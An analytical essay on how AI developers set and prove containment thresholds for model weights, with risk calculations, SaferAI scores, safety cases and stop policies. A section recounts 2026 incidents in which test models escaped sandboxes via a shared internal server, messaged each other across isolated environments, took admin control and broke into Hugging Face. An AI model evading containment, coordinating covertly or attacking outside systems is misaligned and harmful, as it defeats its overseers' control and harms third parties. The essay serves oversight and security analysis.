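*R* = *p₁h₁* + *p₂h₂* + *p₃h₃* + …

with one term for each attacker. To leave an attacker out is to treat that term as zero. This is harmless if the term is small compared with the tolerance, and misleading if it isn't.

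In the invented case, the developer allowed a 0.5% risk per year from theft and brought the criminals' share down to 0.4%. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 15% chance per year of stealing the same weights, and such a theft has a 2% chance of leading to the damage. This adds 0.3 percentage points of risk, bringing the total to 0.7%, which is over the limit. If the chance of damage is only 0.5%, the service adds less than 0.1 percentage points, and the developer can justifiably leave it out. Whether the exclusion is justified therefore depends on the chance that a theft leads to the damage, which the public policies don't give.

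Anthropic explained why it excluded insiders. For weapons, it worried that many people would gain access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also said that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights.

The second point is fair and bears directly on *pᵢ*. The first is weaker, because a jailbreak being more likely than theft doesn't make the risk from theft small. The two also differ in how much harm they do, since a company can patch a jailbreak but can't recall weights that a disgruntled employee has posted online.

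For models that can do AI research, Anthropic argued that the main danger was sabotage by the model inside the company, which does not generally depend on theft. Google, by contrast, recommends SL3 for models that accelerate AI research because a thief could use them to build even more powerful ones. The companies' thresholds for this capability are not identical, so they could both be right, but the comparison shows how much a containment threshold depends on how a company expects harm to happen. Anthropic's current recommendations for the industry do cover theft and malicious insiders once AI can automate top-level research.

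### Whether risk modelling can justify a threshold

Stelling and colleagues want developers to show, before a model becomes dangerous, that meeting the containment threshold would keep the remaining risk within the tolerance. SL3 is worth having only because it reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and whether it reduces that chance enough depends on what the model can do, who might take it and how much risk is acceptable. A threshold set without assessing these factors could be far too low. It could also be too high, which is Google's worry when it says that security can hold back innovation. Settling whether Level 2+ is reckless or SL4 is wasteful would require the same calculation.

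No developer has fully linked its security levels to particular threats. Google DeepMind scored highest for this reasoning, at 50%, followed by OpenAI and Meta at 25% each and the other nine at 10% or less. Part of the problem is that none of the twelve has stated a risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, so they have nothing to compare even a perfect risk estimate with. Google tests whether the risk is "acceptable" and admits that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

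One objection is that nobody can put a sensible probability on theft by a state. Few cases are known, and successful spies keep their thefts secret. Unlike a valve's failure rate, the chance of theft isn't fixed, because an intelligence agency chooses its targets and will try harder as the model becomes more valuable. An estimate of 4% from the company's own staff might even do harm if people mistook a guess for a measurement.

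This is a strong objection to precise estimates but a much weaker one to risk modelling, because the developer can work backwards from the risk it will tolerate. In the invented case, the risk from criminals leaves 0.1 percentage points of the allowance for theft unused. If a theft by the foreign service has a 2% chance of leading to the damage, the service can have at most a 5% chance per year of stealing the weights. The developer then has to decide only whether it can honestly claim that this chance is below 5%. If its experts' answers range from 1% to 50%, it can't. Such wide disagreement is a reason for caution, and the developer should either strengthen its security or admit that it has not shown the risk to be tolerable.

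The backward calculation still needs an estimate of the harm, which may be just as uncertain, so security levels remain a sensible fallback. They let a company say which attackers it is trying to stop even when it can't say how often it would succeed. But the company should then justify its choice of level in words, as Google has begun to do.

Competitors make a threshold harder to set. If a rival guards an equally capable model badly, a thief can steal that one, and expensive security elsewhere may achieve little. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that SaferAI graded both had "marginal risk" clauses for this situation. Anthropic's clause allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the risk. Google's current framework has a similar clause, which lets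 Google judge its security adequate if it matches or exceeds what others apply to models with similar capabilities or risk profiles, even if it falls short of the recommended level.

Matching sets no minimum level of security, because if two companies may each match the other, any shared level satisfies both. The claim that a second badly guarded model adds little risk is also open to question. Suppose Company A has a 5% chance per year of having its weights stolen and Company B has a 20% chance. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 24%. If A relaxes its security to B's level, the chance rises to 36%. A's security makes no difference only if any thief who could steal A's model would have stolen B's anyway and found it just as useful. The matching clause makes even less sense for a model that might copy itself out, since a rival's weak security doesn't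 make that escape less harmful.

Risk modelling doesn't remove this problem. An honest estimate of how much risk a theft would add may be small if criminals already have something equivalent, which is a defensible reason for a lower containment threshold. It matters whether the tolerance applies to the risk that one company adds or to the total risk that the public faces from all of them. If it applies to each company separately, ten companies can stay within their limits while the total goes far beyond what any of them would call acceptable. If it applies to the total, a careful company may have to bear a heavy burden because of someone else's negligence, and Anthropic argues that this could let the least careful developers set the pace.

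Anthropic's current policy is a compromise between the two. The company promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall protection if it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models can make a strong case for safety. If it has a clear lead, it promises to make such a case itself. These commitments can only raise its standards, but they do not cover a close race or a careless rival, where the temptation to relax is greatest. For those cases Anthropic relies mainly on disclosure. It must acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. If a comparison with other developers plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve.

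The research institute GovAI gives this arrangement qualified support in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep in practice. But it also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would lower the standard each of them measures itself against.

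## What counts as proof that containment is sufficient

A company can set a demanding containment threshold and publish every measure it plans to use without having good reason to believe the measures are enough, so SaferAI grades description and proof separately. Criterion 3.1.1.1 covers whether the company has precisely defined its containment measures, planned or already in place, for every threshold. Criterion 3.1.1.2 covers whether it has shown that those measures meet the threshold.

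In the hypothetical case, the list of new measures would earn credit as a description, but the claim that they cut the criminals' chance of theft from 20% to 4% would need proof.

The proof has to exist before the model crosses the risk threshold, because by then the weights are worth stealing and the company has a finished product it wants to sell. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic a score of 25% for proof because version 2.2 of its policy described a process for checking its measures but left gathering the evidence until the ASL-3 standard already applied. They want companies to settle these questions early and leave as little as possible to discretion when a model reaches the threshold.

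Early proof becomes outdated. A test of a network in January is weak evidence about the same network in September, after the company has hired people and added services. A reasonable compromise is to make the main argument early, state which test results would overturn it, and repeat the tests when the model reaches the threshold.

SaferAI accepts evidence that the measures are likely to meet the threshold, provided that the company states how confident it is. That confidence level can determine whether the measures pass. Suppose the developer in the invented case is 80% confident that the chance of theft is 4%, but sees a 20% chance that it has overlooked something and that the true figure is still 20%. The overall chance of theft is then 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2%, which is above the 5% threshold even though the 4% estimate alone would have met it.

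A company that only describes a process for gathering proof, such as a programme of security reviews, can score at most 50%. Amazon scored 50%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 25% for testing their measures, and the other eight companies scored 10% or 0%. Stelling and colleagues conclude that none of the twelve has proven its containment measures sufficient.

### How description and proof add up

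Description counts for 60% of the containment score and proof for 40%.

| Company | Description | Proof | Containment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 10% | 49% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| G42 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Cohere | 25% | 10% | 19% |
| Meta | 10% | 10% | 10% |
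| Magic | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Amazon's score is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74. Microsoft's is 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 10 = 49, and Anthropic's is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40. The other nine companies' scores fit the same weights. A summary table in the study's appendix appears to give the weight for description as 35% instead of 60%. This is probably a slip, since 35% and 40% don't add up to 100%, and even after rescaling, Amazon would get 69 instead of 74. A company's mark for outside verification replaces the combined score if it is higher, but none of the twelve had a higher mark.

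These weights reward description more than proof. A company that described its measures perfectly but had only a process for seeking proof could score 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80%, so Amazon's 74% is close to the maximum possible without proof. NVIDIA scored zero for proof but ranked above Google DeepMind, and Microsoft ranked above Anthropic and OpenAI, which both scored higher on proof.

Proof that containment is sufficient makes up only 1.75% of the overall score (0.4 × 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.25). It accounts for 40% of the marks for containment, which accounts for 35% of the marks for mitigation. Mitigation is half of risk treatment, and risk treatment is a quarter of the total. A flawless proof would raise Amazon's total by less than one point.

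Amazon's score of 90% for description also looks generous. The criterion requires measures for every threshold, and the graders acknowledge that Amazon did not explicitly tie its measures to any threshold. They assumed that every measure Amazon listed applies to all its models, including the most dangerous. Microsoft scored 75%, although it tied specific measures to capability levels.

### What Amazon's formal verification proves

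Amazon's mark for proof is based on its internal security reviews and on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. In the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote, Amazon explains that its engineers first write an ideal model of a piece of software, including all the states it should be able to reach, and then prove that the real code satisfies every property of that model. Amazon does this for encryption algorithms, access-control systems, and parts of its network security. It reruns the proofs whenever a programmer changes the code and rejects any change that fails.

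Proof has an important advantage over testing because it covers every possible input, including those no attacker has thought of yet. If Amazon has verified the code that checks permissions, it can be very confident that nobody will get past that code without the right permission.

The proof does not establish that the right people have permission. It still holds if an employee with legitimate access takes a bribe, a thief steals that employee's login and security key, or an administrator gives the wrong team access by mistake. It also covers only the components that Amazon has verified, and an attacker can target the others.

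Proving that an encryption library is correct also doesn't show that Amazon meets its containment threshold, which Stelling and colleagues took to be that malicious actors cannot reliably get critical capabilities out of the model. In its published framework, Amazon promises not to deploy models above its risk thresholds without "appropriate safeguards", but it doesn't specify how much protection is appropriate. Stelling and colleagues gave partial credit because they think formal methods lend themselves easily to proof of sufficiency, but "easily" seems too strong. Amazon would first need a threshold precise enough to prove something about, and then an argument that accounts for all the people, suppliers and unverified programs that the proof doesn't cover.

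*Containment Verification* (2026) applies formal methods more directly to the escape of a model. It requires a proof that the layer of software between an AI model and everything the model might affect enforces the stated safety properties, whatever the model outputs. Because the proof treats the model as a black box, it needs no assumptions about the model's goals or capabilities and would apply equally to later models. The proof shows that containment is sufficient only if the stated properties are the right ones and every route out passes through the layer. The work of writing such proofs by hand has also limited their use.

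### What each kind of evidence can establish

The main kinds of evidence run roughly from weakest to strongest in this table.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of controls | What the company says it does | Whether the controls exist or work |
| Configuration review | That the controls are switched on and set up as described | Whether an attacker can get round them |
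| Penetration test | Whether testers with a certain skill, budget and set of permissions found a way in | Better attackers, and any routes that were off limits |
| Attack exercise at the level of the named attacker | How the whole system, staff included, holds up against the kind of attacker in the threshold | Stronger attackers, and successes too rare to show up in a few trials |
| Formal verification of a component | That the component meets its specification for every input | A wrong specification, other components, and people |
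| Safety case | Why all the evidence together supports the claim that containment meets the threshold | False assumptions and overlooked routes |

Formal verification is hard to rank against other evidence because it gives more certainty than any test, but usually about a much smaller claim. If the threshold is that criminals should have at most a 5% chance of stealing the weights, an exercise in which skilled people spend six months trying to steal them is more relevant than a proof about one software library. A developer that can afford both should use proofs for the components that everything else depends on and the exercise for the system as a whole.

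Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contains examples from the middle of the table. Anthropic expected its audits to include checks on a sample of its controls and regular tests by well-known expert attackers. These are useful, but the policy did not specify which results would meet the standard. Anthropic also estimated that 5–10% of employees would need to work on security, and SaferAI scored this 10% on quantitative thresholds. A staffing figure is weaker evidence than any of the above, since a company can employ many security staff and still be breached.

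### Why failed attacks prove so little

A successful attack is much more informative than a failed one. If a small team of contractors gets to the weights, a foreign intelligence service could too, but the team's failure is only weak evidence that stronger attackers would also fail.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its security would stop such a service. It hires a good commercial team, which fails to get in. If the security is strong enough to stop the service, the team would fail 95% of the time. But the team has less money and patience than the service, so it would also fail perhaps 80% of the time if the security were too weak. The developer's confidence should therefore rise from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. If the team had been as capable as the service and would have failed only 30% of the time against the weaker security, its failure would have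 raised the developer's confidence to 76%.

Even tests at the right level cannot establish a low probability by themselves. If an attack has a 5% chance of success, there is a slightly less than 5% chance that 59 attempts will all fail. So the developer in the invented case would need about 59 failed attempts, with no successes, to be 95% confident that the true chance was below 5%. Because its threshold is 5% per year, each attempt would have to represent a year's work by a well-funded criminal gang. Nobody will run that experiment, and the company's systems would have changed completely before it ended.

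The same problem affects sandboxes, where the attacker may be the model itself. As long as developers keep making more capable models, any test a sandbox has passed will have been against a weaker model than the one it must contain next.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

No single test can show that containment is sufficient, so the developer needs an argument that combines different kinds of evidence. Engineers in other industries call this a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a specified way. The paper identifies four parts: the scope within which the argument holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments.

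Safety cases were first used in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had traditionally shown that a product was safe by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that the rules did not encourage companies to think through the safety of the whole system. A safety case must therefore show that the outcome is safe, not just that the design follows a standard or that engineers tested it with the best available methods. SaferAI's cap of 50% for a mere process reflects the same idea. Buhl and colleagues also say that reviewers should assume a system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

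A containment safety case for the invented developer might have a scope of one AI model, stored in one place, for one year. The objective is that a well-funded criminal group has at most a 5% chance of stealing the weights in that time. The argument is that such a group could break in from outside, corrupt an employee or get in through a supplier, with chances of success of 2%, 1% and 1%, or about 4% in total. The evidence might be an attack exercise for the break-in, access records and background checks for the employee, and a configuration review for the supplier.

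Laying the argument out like this makes it much easier to attack. A reviewer can ask where the 1% for suppliers came from, or point out that old copies of the weights remain in a backup. If the backup adds another 2%, the total is 6% and the case fails. With only a list of controls, the reviewer might never have noticed that the backup had been left out.

A safety case must also explain how the protections depend on one another. Suppose three barriers protect the weights, and each has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.1%. But if all three rely on the same login system, and an attacker has a 5% chance of taking it over, the risk is at least 5%, which is fifty times as high. Reviewers could check the configuration of each barrier, find no faults, and still miss this shared dependency.

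Whether containment is sufficient depends as much on the risk target as on the evidence. As an example of a target, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. With a 4% chance of theft, a developer could meet that target only if fewer than one theft in 400,000 led to such an event. No improvement in containment that anyone can now test would be enough alone, so the developer would have to argue mainly that the stolen model couldn't do much harm.

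Buhl and colleagues report critics' main objection to safety cases, which is that they give a false sense of assurance because a good one is very hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. The objection has some force for containment, since a company could put guesses in a diagram and present the result as engineering. But a company that simply says its security is "appropriate" has made the same guesses without writing them down.

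### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's August technical report describes what the company had assumed about the sandbox and what happened to it.

Each test was supposed to run in its own isolated environment with limited or no internet access. Models often need extra software for their tasks, so OpenAI provided it through an internal server instead of letting them download it from outside. It expected this to reduce contact with the outside world. The restrictions varied by task, and OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

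The internal server was the weak point. Many tests accessed it with the same login, so agents in supposedly separate environments could use it to leave each other messages. On 8 May an agent tried to reach the internet through the server and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded with the same general kind of attack, partly by using information from those messages. The failure on 8 May therefore did not show that the barrier was sound.

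An internal team noticed some of this in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the server had broken down under the load, they found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents got onto the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

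A configuration review would not have been enough. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls correctly blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet directly, but the agent then got around them through the internal server. An inspector who had checked only the network controls could truthfully have reported that they worked.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, ran their own code there and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eleven days after the agents got out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response.

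In SaferAI's terms, this was mainly a failure of proof. OpenAI had received 25% on that criterion because it tested its measures but had not shown in advance that they were sufficient. Here it had an isolated environment, network controls and monitoring, but these did not contain the models it was testing. The repairs of early July had the same weakness, because closing the holes that the agents had already used did not show that there were no others. Only evidence that there were no others could have justified starting again.

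The events are also relevant to a separate criterion, in which graders check whether a company would notice if its protections stopped meeting the threshold. OpenAI scored 50% on it. Its monitoring raised alarms, but the people responsible for responding did not understand the agents' messages to one another.

SaferAI graded OpenAI's framework, which concentrates on protecting models from thieves, but the escape happened in a research environment where the attackers were the models themselves. The escape was therefore not a test of OpenAI's whole score. OpenAI points out that the tests ran without the safeguards it uses in its products. The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, so its size alone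 would not have suggested that it was a stronger attacker.

Safeguards were indeed missing, which makes containment more important. Developers deliberately switch safeguards off in such tests to find out what a model can do at its most dangerous. The sandbox then has to provide nearly all the protection, so this is when a developer most needs proof that it will hold. A proof of the kind in *Containment Verification* would have helped only if the boundary it covered had included the internal server. If the proof had listed the server as a permitted connection instead, the models would still have got out, even if the mathematics was right.

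On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models, like OpenAI's, had reached outside systems from test environments it had believed to be isolated. Both companies scored 40% for containment and 25% for proof. Two cases are too few to show that low scores predict escapes, and Amazon's higher scores came largely from controls against a different kind of attacker. But the cases show that a developer's belief that a test environment is isolated is poor evidence that it is.

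### Whether publishing proof helps attackers

Companies have reason not to publish a thorough safety case, because it would show a thief the possible routes of attack, the chance of success on each, and the weaknesses that testers found. Even the confidence level could help a thief choose which company to attack.

This objection is right about the details. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows the design and lacks only the key, and a good encryption system stays secure even then. Most of a company's security is less robust because it depends on details such as who works the night shift, which server still needs an update and how quickly anyone reads the alarms. Keeping those details secret does delay attackers.

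A company can withhold network plans and unrepaired flaws and still publish the threshold, the kinds of attacker it covers, the kinds of evidence it has, its overall confidence, the date and the main assumptions. Elsewhere, SaferAI's rubric lets companies remove dangerous information from the risk models they publish, and sensitive information from outside reports on their safeguards against misuse. The criterion for proof of containment has no such clause but should, because the case for redaction is at least as strong there.

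Companies' existing publications also suggest that the danger is manageable. Amazon has published a detailed description of its security. OpenAI told the maker of its server software about one of the flaws on 6 July and published a detailed account of the agents' actions the following month. Waiting until a flaw is fixed removes much of the risk of describing it. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, on the day the account appeared, that some questions still remained open.

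Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders can't tell a company with excellent confidential proof from one with none. The usual remedy is to show the full case to someone trustworthy and publish only the conclusion. SaferAI's scoring allows this, because a high enough mark for outside verification replaces the marks for description and proof. A company could in principle earn full marks for containment while keeping the details of its defences secret, provided the outside examination was rigorous enough.

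## What a stop policy does

A stop policy is a developer's commitment to halt development or deployment if it cannot show that its protection meets a required threshold. In the invented case, the developer had to cut the criminals' chance of stealing the weights to 5% per year before its model scored 60% on the hacking test. If the model is about to reach 60% and the new storage isn't ready, the threshold alone doesn't determine what the company does next.

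A complete stop policy has five parts, which the invented developer might fill in as follows.

| Part | The invented developer's version |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The model scores 50%, ten points below the risk threshold, and nobody has shown that containment meets the 5% limit |
| Burden of proof | The security team must show that containment meets the limit. Nobody has to show that it doesn't |
| What halts | Training, internal use and release of the model, whose weights go into offline storage |
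| Who decides | An executive who is responsible for risk but not for the launch date. Only the board can overrule her |
| What ends the halt | The same proof that would have prevented it |

The ten-point margin allows for the time between tests. If the score rises by five points a month and the company tests every two months, the model can be ten points past the threshold before anyone notices. Stelling and colleagues want companies to explain how they would pause before the risk becomes unacceptable. They note that Anthropic's first policy mentioned a numerical safety buffer and planning for a pause, and that version 2.2 would have scored higher if Anthropic had kept them.

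SaferAI's criterion for stop policies (2.2.4) covers only some of these parts. It requires a commitment to pause, a process for pausing in time (or a credible plan for one), and a process for withdrawing a model already on the market. The question of who decides comes under governance. The criterion counts for 3.25% of the overall score (0.2 × 0.65 × 0.25), which is small but almost twice the weight of proof that containment is sufficient.

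### When proof is missing

Campos and colleagues wrote that development must be put on hold if the required threshold "cannot be achieved". The title of criterion 2.2.4 repeats the phrase, but its checklist requires a halt if the threshold "cannot be shown to have been satisfied". The second wording is much stricter because a lack of proof is enough to require a halt.

Suppose a company wants to be 95% sure before it concludes that containment is adequate or inadequate. If its policy is to halt when containment is shown to be inadequate, it halts only when its confidence in containment drops below 5%. If its policy is to halt unless containment is shown to be adequate, it halts whenever its confidence is below 95%. The two policies give different results between those thresholds, where most real cases probably fall. In the earlier example of attack exercises, a commercial team's failure to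 break in raised the developer's confidence from 50% to 54%, and failure by a team as capable as a foreign intelligence service would have raised it to 76%. In both cases, the company would halt under SaferAI's wording and continue under the laxer reading.

If 76% is a fair estimate, a strict policy delays the company unnecessarily in about three out of four such halts, because containment is actually good enough. The halt is still worthwhile if the loss from the delay is less than 24% of the extra harm expected where containment is inadequate. This makes halting easy to justify for a model that could help cause a catastrophe, but hard to justify for one that couldn't.

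Taken literally, SaferAI's wording would have halted any of the twelve companies whose model had crossed a risk threshold, because none of them has proven its containment sufficient. Companies would understandably prefer softer wording.

The checklist also sets no threshold for how confident a company must be before it has "shown" something, so one company could settle for 60% and another insist on 99%. And it lets a company end the halt once it has implemented sufficient controls, without explicitly requiring it to show that they work, so the company could restart on weaker evidence than it would have needed to avoid stopping. The sensible fix is to require the same proof for restarting as for avoiding a halt.

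### What has to stop

Halting a model's release does little for containment, because a thief can still steal the weights of an unreleased model. Amazon's promise not to deploy a dangerous model publicly without safeguards would still allow it to train the model, store it and use it internally, and the weights would be just as valuable to a thief.

Halting training keeps the weights from becoming more valuable but does not secure the existing ones. If the invented developer only stops training at 60%, the criminals still have a 20% chance per year of stealing a valuable model. Halting internal use helps more, since it takes copies off running servers and removes opportunities for the model to act. The most useful step is probably to move the weights to storage with no network connection, or to delete them. A stop policy intended to support containment should therefore specify what happens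 to the weights, rather than only promise to "pause".

OpenAI's framework makes some of these distinctions. In the passages that METR reproduces, OpenAI requires security controls during development once a model reaches the High level, and safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". This is the right approach for a model that might be stolen or escape before it is released.

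Withdrawal works only for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the decision to release them is the last one a stop policy can affect.

### From responsible scaling to the Seoul pledge

Safety frameworks have included the idea of stopping from the start. Scaling means making models more capable by training them with more data and computing power, and a "responsible scaling policy" was supposed to allow this only if it was safe. Anthropic called its first policy, from September 2023, a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless measures kept the risk acceptable.

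Campos and colleagues describe the underlying logic as "if-then", a form they take from Holden Karnofsky, a long-time writer on AI risk. If a model reaches a certain capability, then a certain level of protection must be in place. The stop policy specifies what happens if the model reaches that capability without the protection in place, which the if-then form leaves open.

In the Seoul pledge of 2024, AI companies jointly committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, though each company would choose its own thresholds and judge for itself whether it had met them.

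The pledge covered both development and deployment, but only half of the published frameworks do. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and for halting development in eight. Six companies are on both lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver, Amazon and xAI cover only deployment, Magic and NVIDIA cover only development, and Cohere covers neither. Having both does not guarantee a firm promise, since Google DeepMind scored 10% for its stop policy in SaferAI's appendix.

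### What four companies promised

Stelling and colleagues gave their highest mark for a stop policy, 50%, to four companies.

| Company | Commitment | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To "halt further development" at the Critical level | Does not cover withdrawing a released model |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | To pause training of more capable models, and to withdraw a released one as a last resort | On deployment, promises only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" |
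| Meta | To stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario |
| xAI | That it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Optional, and only for risks that are "material and unjustifiable" |

Meta's commitment is the plainest of the four, but it applies only if someone at Meta concludes both that the model has reached the critical threshold and that nothing can be done about it. Uncertainty on either point would not stop development. The word "uniquely" also excludes a model that is no worse than one already available elsewhere.

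xAI's 50% looks generous. The study is supposed to mark "may" below "will", and xAI could leave a dangerous system running without breaking its word. Stelling and colleagues themselves document how the company's language softened between February and August 2025. "Would" became "may" in several places, and a promise to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that xAI may do so. An earlier draft of the framework also contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the August version. By then it had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. If xAI had kept them and attached a firm stop policy, its own model would have triggered it.

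The people who decide whether to stop are usually those with the most reason to continue. OpenAI's leadership is responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", and can make them without the internal group that advises it on safety. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination. G42 has a management committee for such matters, made up of its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel.

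Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, scored 75% for their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead, but none scored above 50% for a commitment to stop. Companies describe how they will make the decision more fully than they describe what would require them to stop.

A stop policy that leaves the decision to the company's discretion is almost impossible to break. If a company promises that it *will* halt when a test score passes 60% without proof of containment, an outsider who learns the score and sees no halt can accuse it of breaking its promise. If the company says only that it *may* halt, it can halt or continue without violating the policy. Discretion can still be reasonable. Someone who writes a rule in 2025 can't foresee every model of 2027, and a rigid rule might halt a harmless project because of a badly designed test.

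### Whether the top mark was 50% or 75%

The study's main text gives all four companies a mark of 50%, but a table in the appendix appears to give Meta 75%, Anthropic and xAI 50%, and OpenAI 25%.

The totals show that 50% is the right stop policy mark for both Meta and OpenAI. The stop policy counts for 13% of the score for risk analysis and evaluation, so changing its mark by 25 points changes that score by 3.25 points. In the appendix, Meta scores 30% for risk analysis and evaluation with a stop policy mark of 75%, and OpenAI scores 25% with a mark of 25%. Changing both marks to 50% lowers Meta's score to 27% and raises OpenAI's to 28%, which matches the main results.

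The appendix table is therefore probably left over from an earlier round of scoring, and 50% is the correct score. This would also explain why one passage in the main text still ranks Meta first on risk analysis and evaluation, and why the study's summary of Meta calls its stop policy the best of the twelve. The change adds about 0.8 points to OpenAI's overall score, almost as much as the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

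### Whether a threshold needs a stop policy

The argument for stop policies is that a containment threshold requires protection only if a developer that misses it has to stop. The threshold is the weakest protection that keeps risk within the developer's tolerance, so a developer whose containment falls short is running more risk than it has said it will accept, and it accepts that risk if it carries on.

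If the developer set its threshold correctly and without a margin, containment that misses the threshold means excessive risk by definition. But Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins, which allow a developer to miss its threshold while staying within its risk limit. Suppose the invented developer aims for a 3% chance of theft and achieves 4%. It has missed its threshold, but its estimated risk is 0.4% and its limit for theft is 0.5%. There is still a case for halting, because the margin exists in case the estimate is wrong, and it offers little protection if the company uses it up whenever a deadline approaches.

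No developer has put a figure on its risk tolerance, so nobody can show that a particular shortfall takes a company over its limit. Outsiders can still say that the company has fallen below a standard it chose for itself, presumably for a reason.

The claim that carrying on means accepting the risk depends on how long the company carries on. The tolerance is a figure per year, so a brief lapse might fit within it. In the invented case, the chance of theft is 20% per year with the old security and 4% with the new, and the limit is 5%. If the model spends *w* weeks of the year under the old security, the chance of theft over the whole year is roughly

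20% × *w*/52 + 4% × (52 − *w*)/52.

The chance stays within 5% only if *w* is at most about three weeks. At six weeks it is about 5.8%. So a short grace period can be legitimate, and Anthropic's old promise to "act promptly" was not empty in principle. But the company should calculate the length of that period beforehand and halt when it runs out, because otherwise "promptly" can mean however long the repairs take.

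A stop policy is a company's promise to limit the capability of its models until containment catches up. The company often can't improve containment in the short run, but it can control capability. It can still sell its older models, train small ones and do research that doesn't need the dangerous model, so it has options between continuing at full speed and closing the laboratory.

Companies also have commercial reasons to protect their weights, since the weights are worth a great deal of money and customers dislike thefts. These reasons may often be enough. But a company that protects its weights for commercial reasons will do so only as far as their commercial value justifies, and that value does not include the harm a theft would do to everyone else.

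A second, harder objection is that a voluntary stop policy doesn't strictly require anything either, because the company that wrote it can rewrite it. Anthropic, for example, widened its exclusion for insiders one week before it released the first model that needed the ASL-3 standard. But a company with a stop policy must still halt, break its promise or change the promise in public, and each of these gives employees, customers and journalists something definite to ask about. Where companies can be fined for violating their own frameworks, a firm promise to halt also creates a legal risk that saying they "may" halt does not.

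Much of a stop policy's benefit may come before anyone has to stop, and a policy could succeed completely without ever being used. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most risk management before the final training run, because strong containment takes a long time to build and commercial pressure grows as the release approaches. They note that developers can forecast which thresholds a model will cross by using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources spent on training it. If new storage takes eighteen months to build and the training run takes four, a company that really expects to halt without the storage has to start building it fourteen months before training begins.

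### The case against stopping alone

The argument so far depends on total risk falling when a company stops. The company's own contribution to the risk certainly falls, but the main objection to unilateral stop policies is that everyone else's may rise.

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues point out that Anthropic explained its reasons at length in public, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some of their commitments without clear justification. Anthropic's main reason is that if careful developers stop and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace. On this view, less careful developers would still build the dangerous technology, while the company that stopped would lose customers and staff to its rivals, and with them its ability to study the most capable models and influence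 how the industry behaves.

According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Karnofsky, writing about version 3, holds that overly rigid commitments can distort the assessment of risk. This could happen if a bad test result automatically stops the company's most important project, because the people who design and interpret the test would then be under pressure to avoid one.

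These are serious arguments, and they depend on how much a careful company's presence reduces its rivals' risk. As a rough example, suppose a careful company creates a 2% risk of catastrophe per year and a careless rival creates 6%, for a total of about 8%. If the careful company stops, the total rises only if the rival's risk goes above 8%. So to justify continuing on these grounds, the careful company must believe that its presence keeps the rival's risk more than two percentage points lower than it would be if the company stopped.

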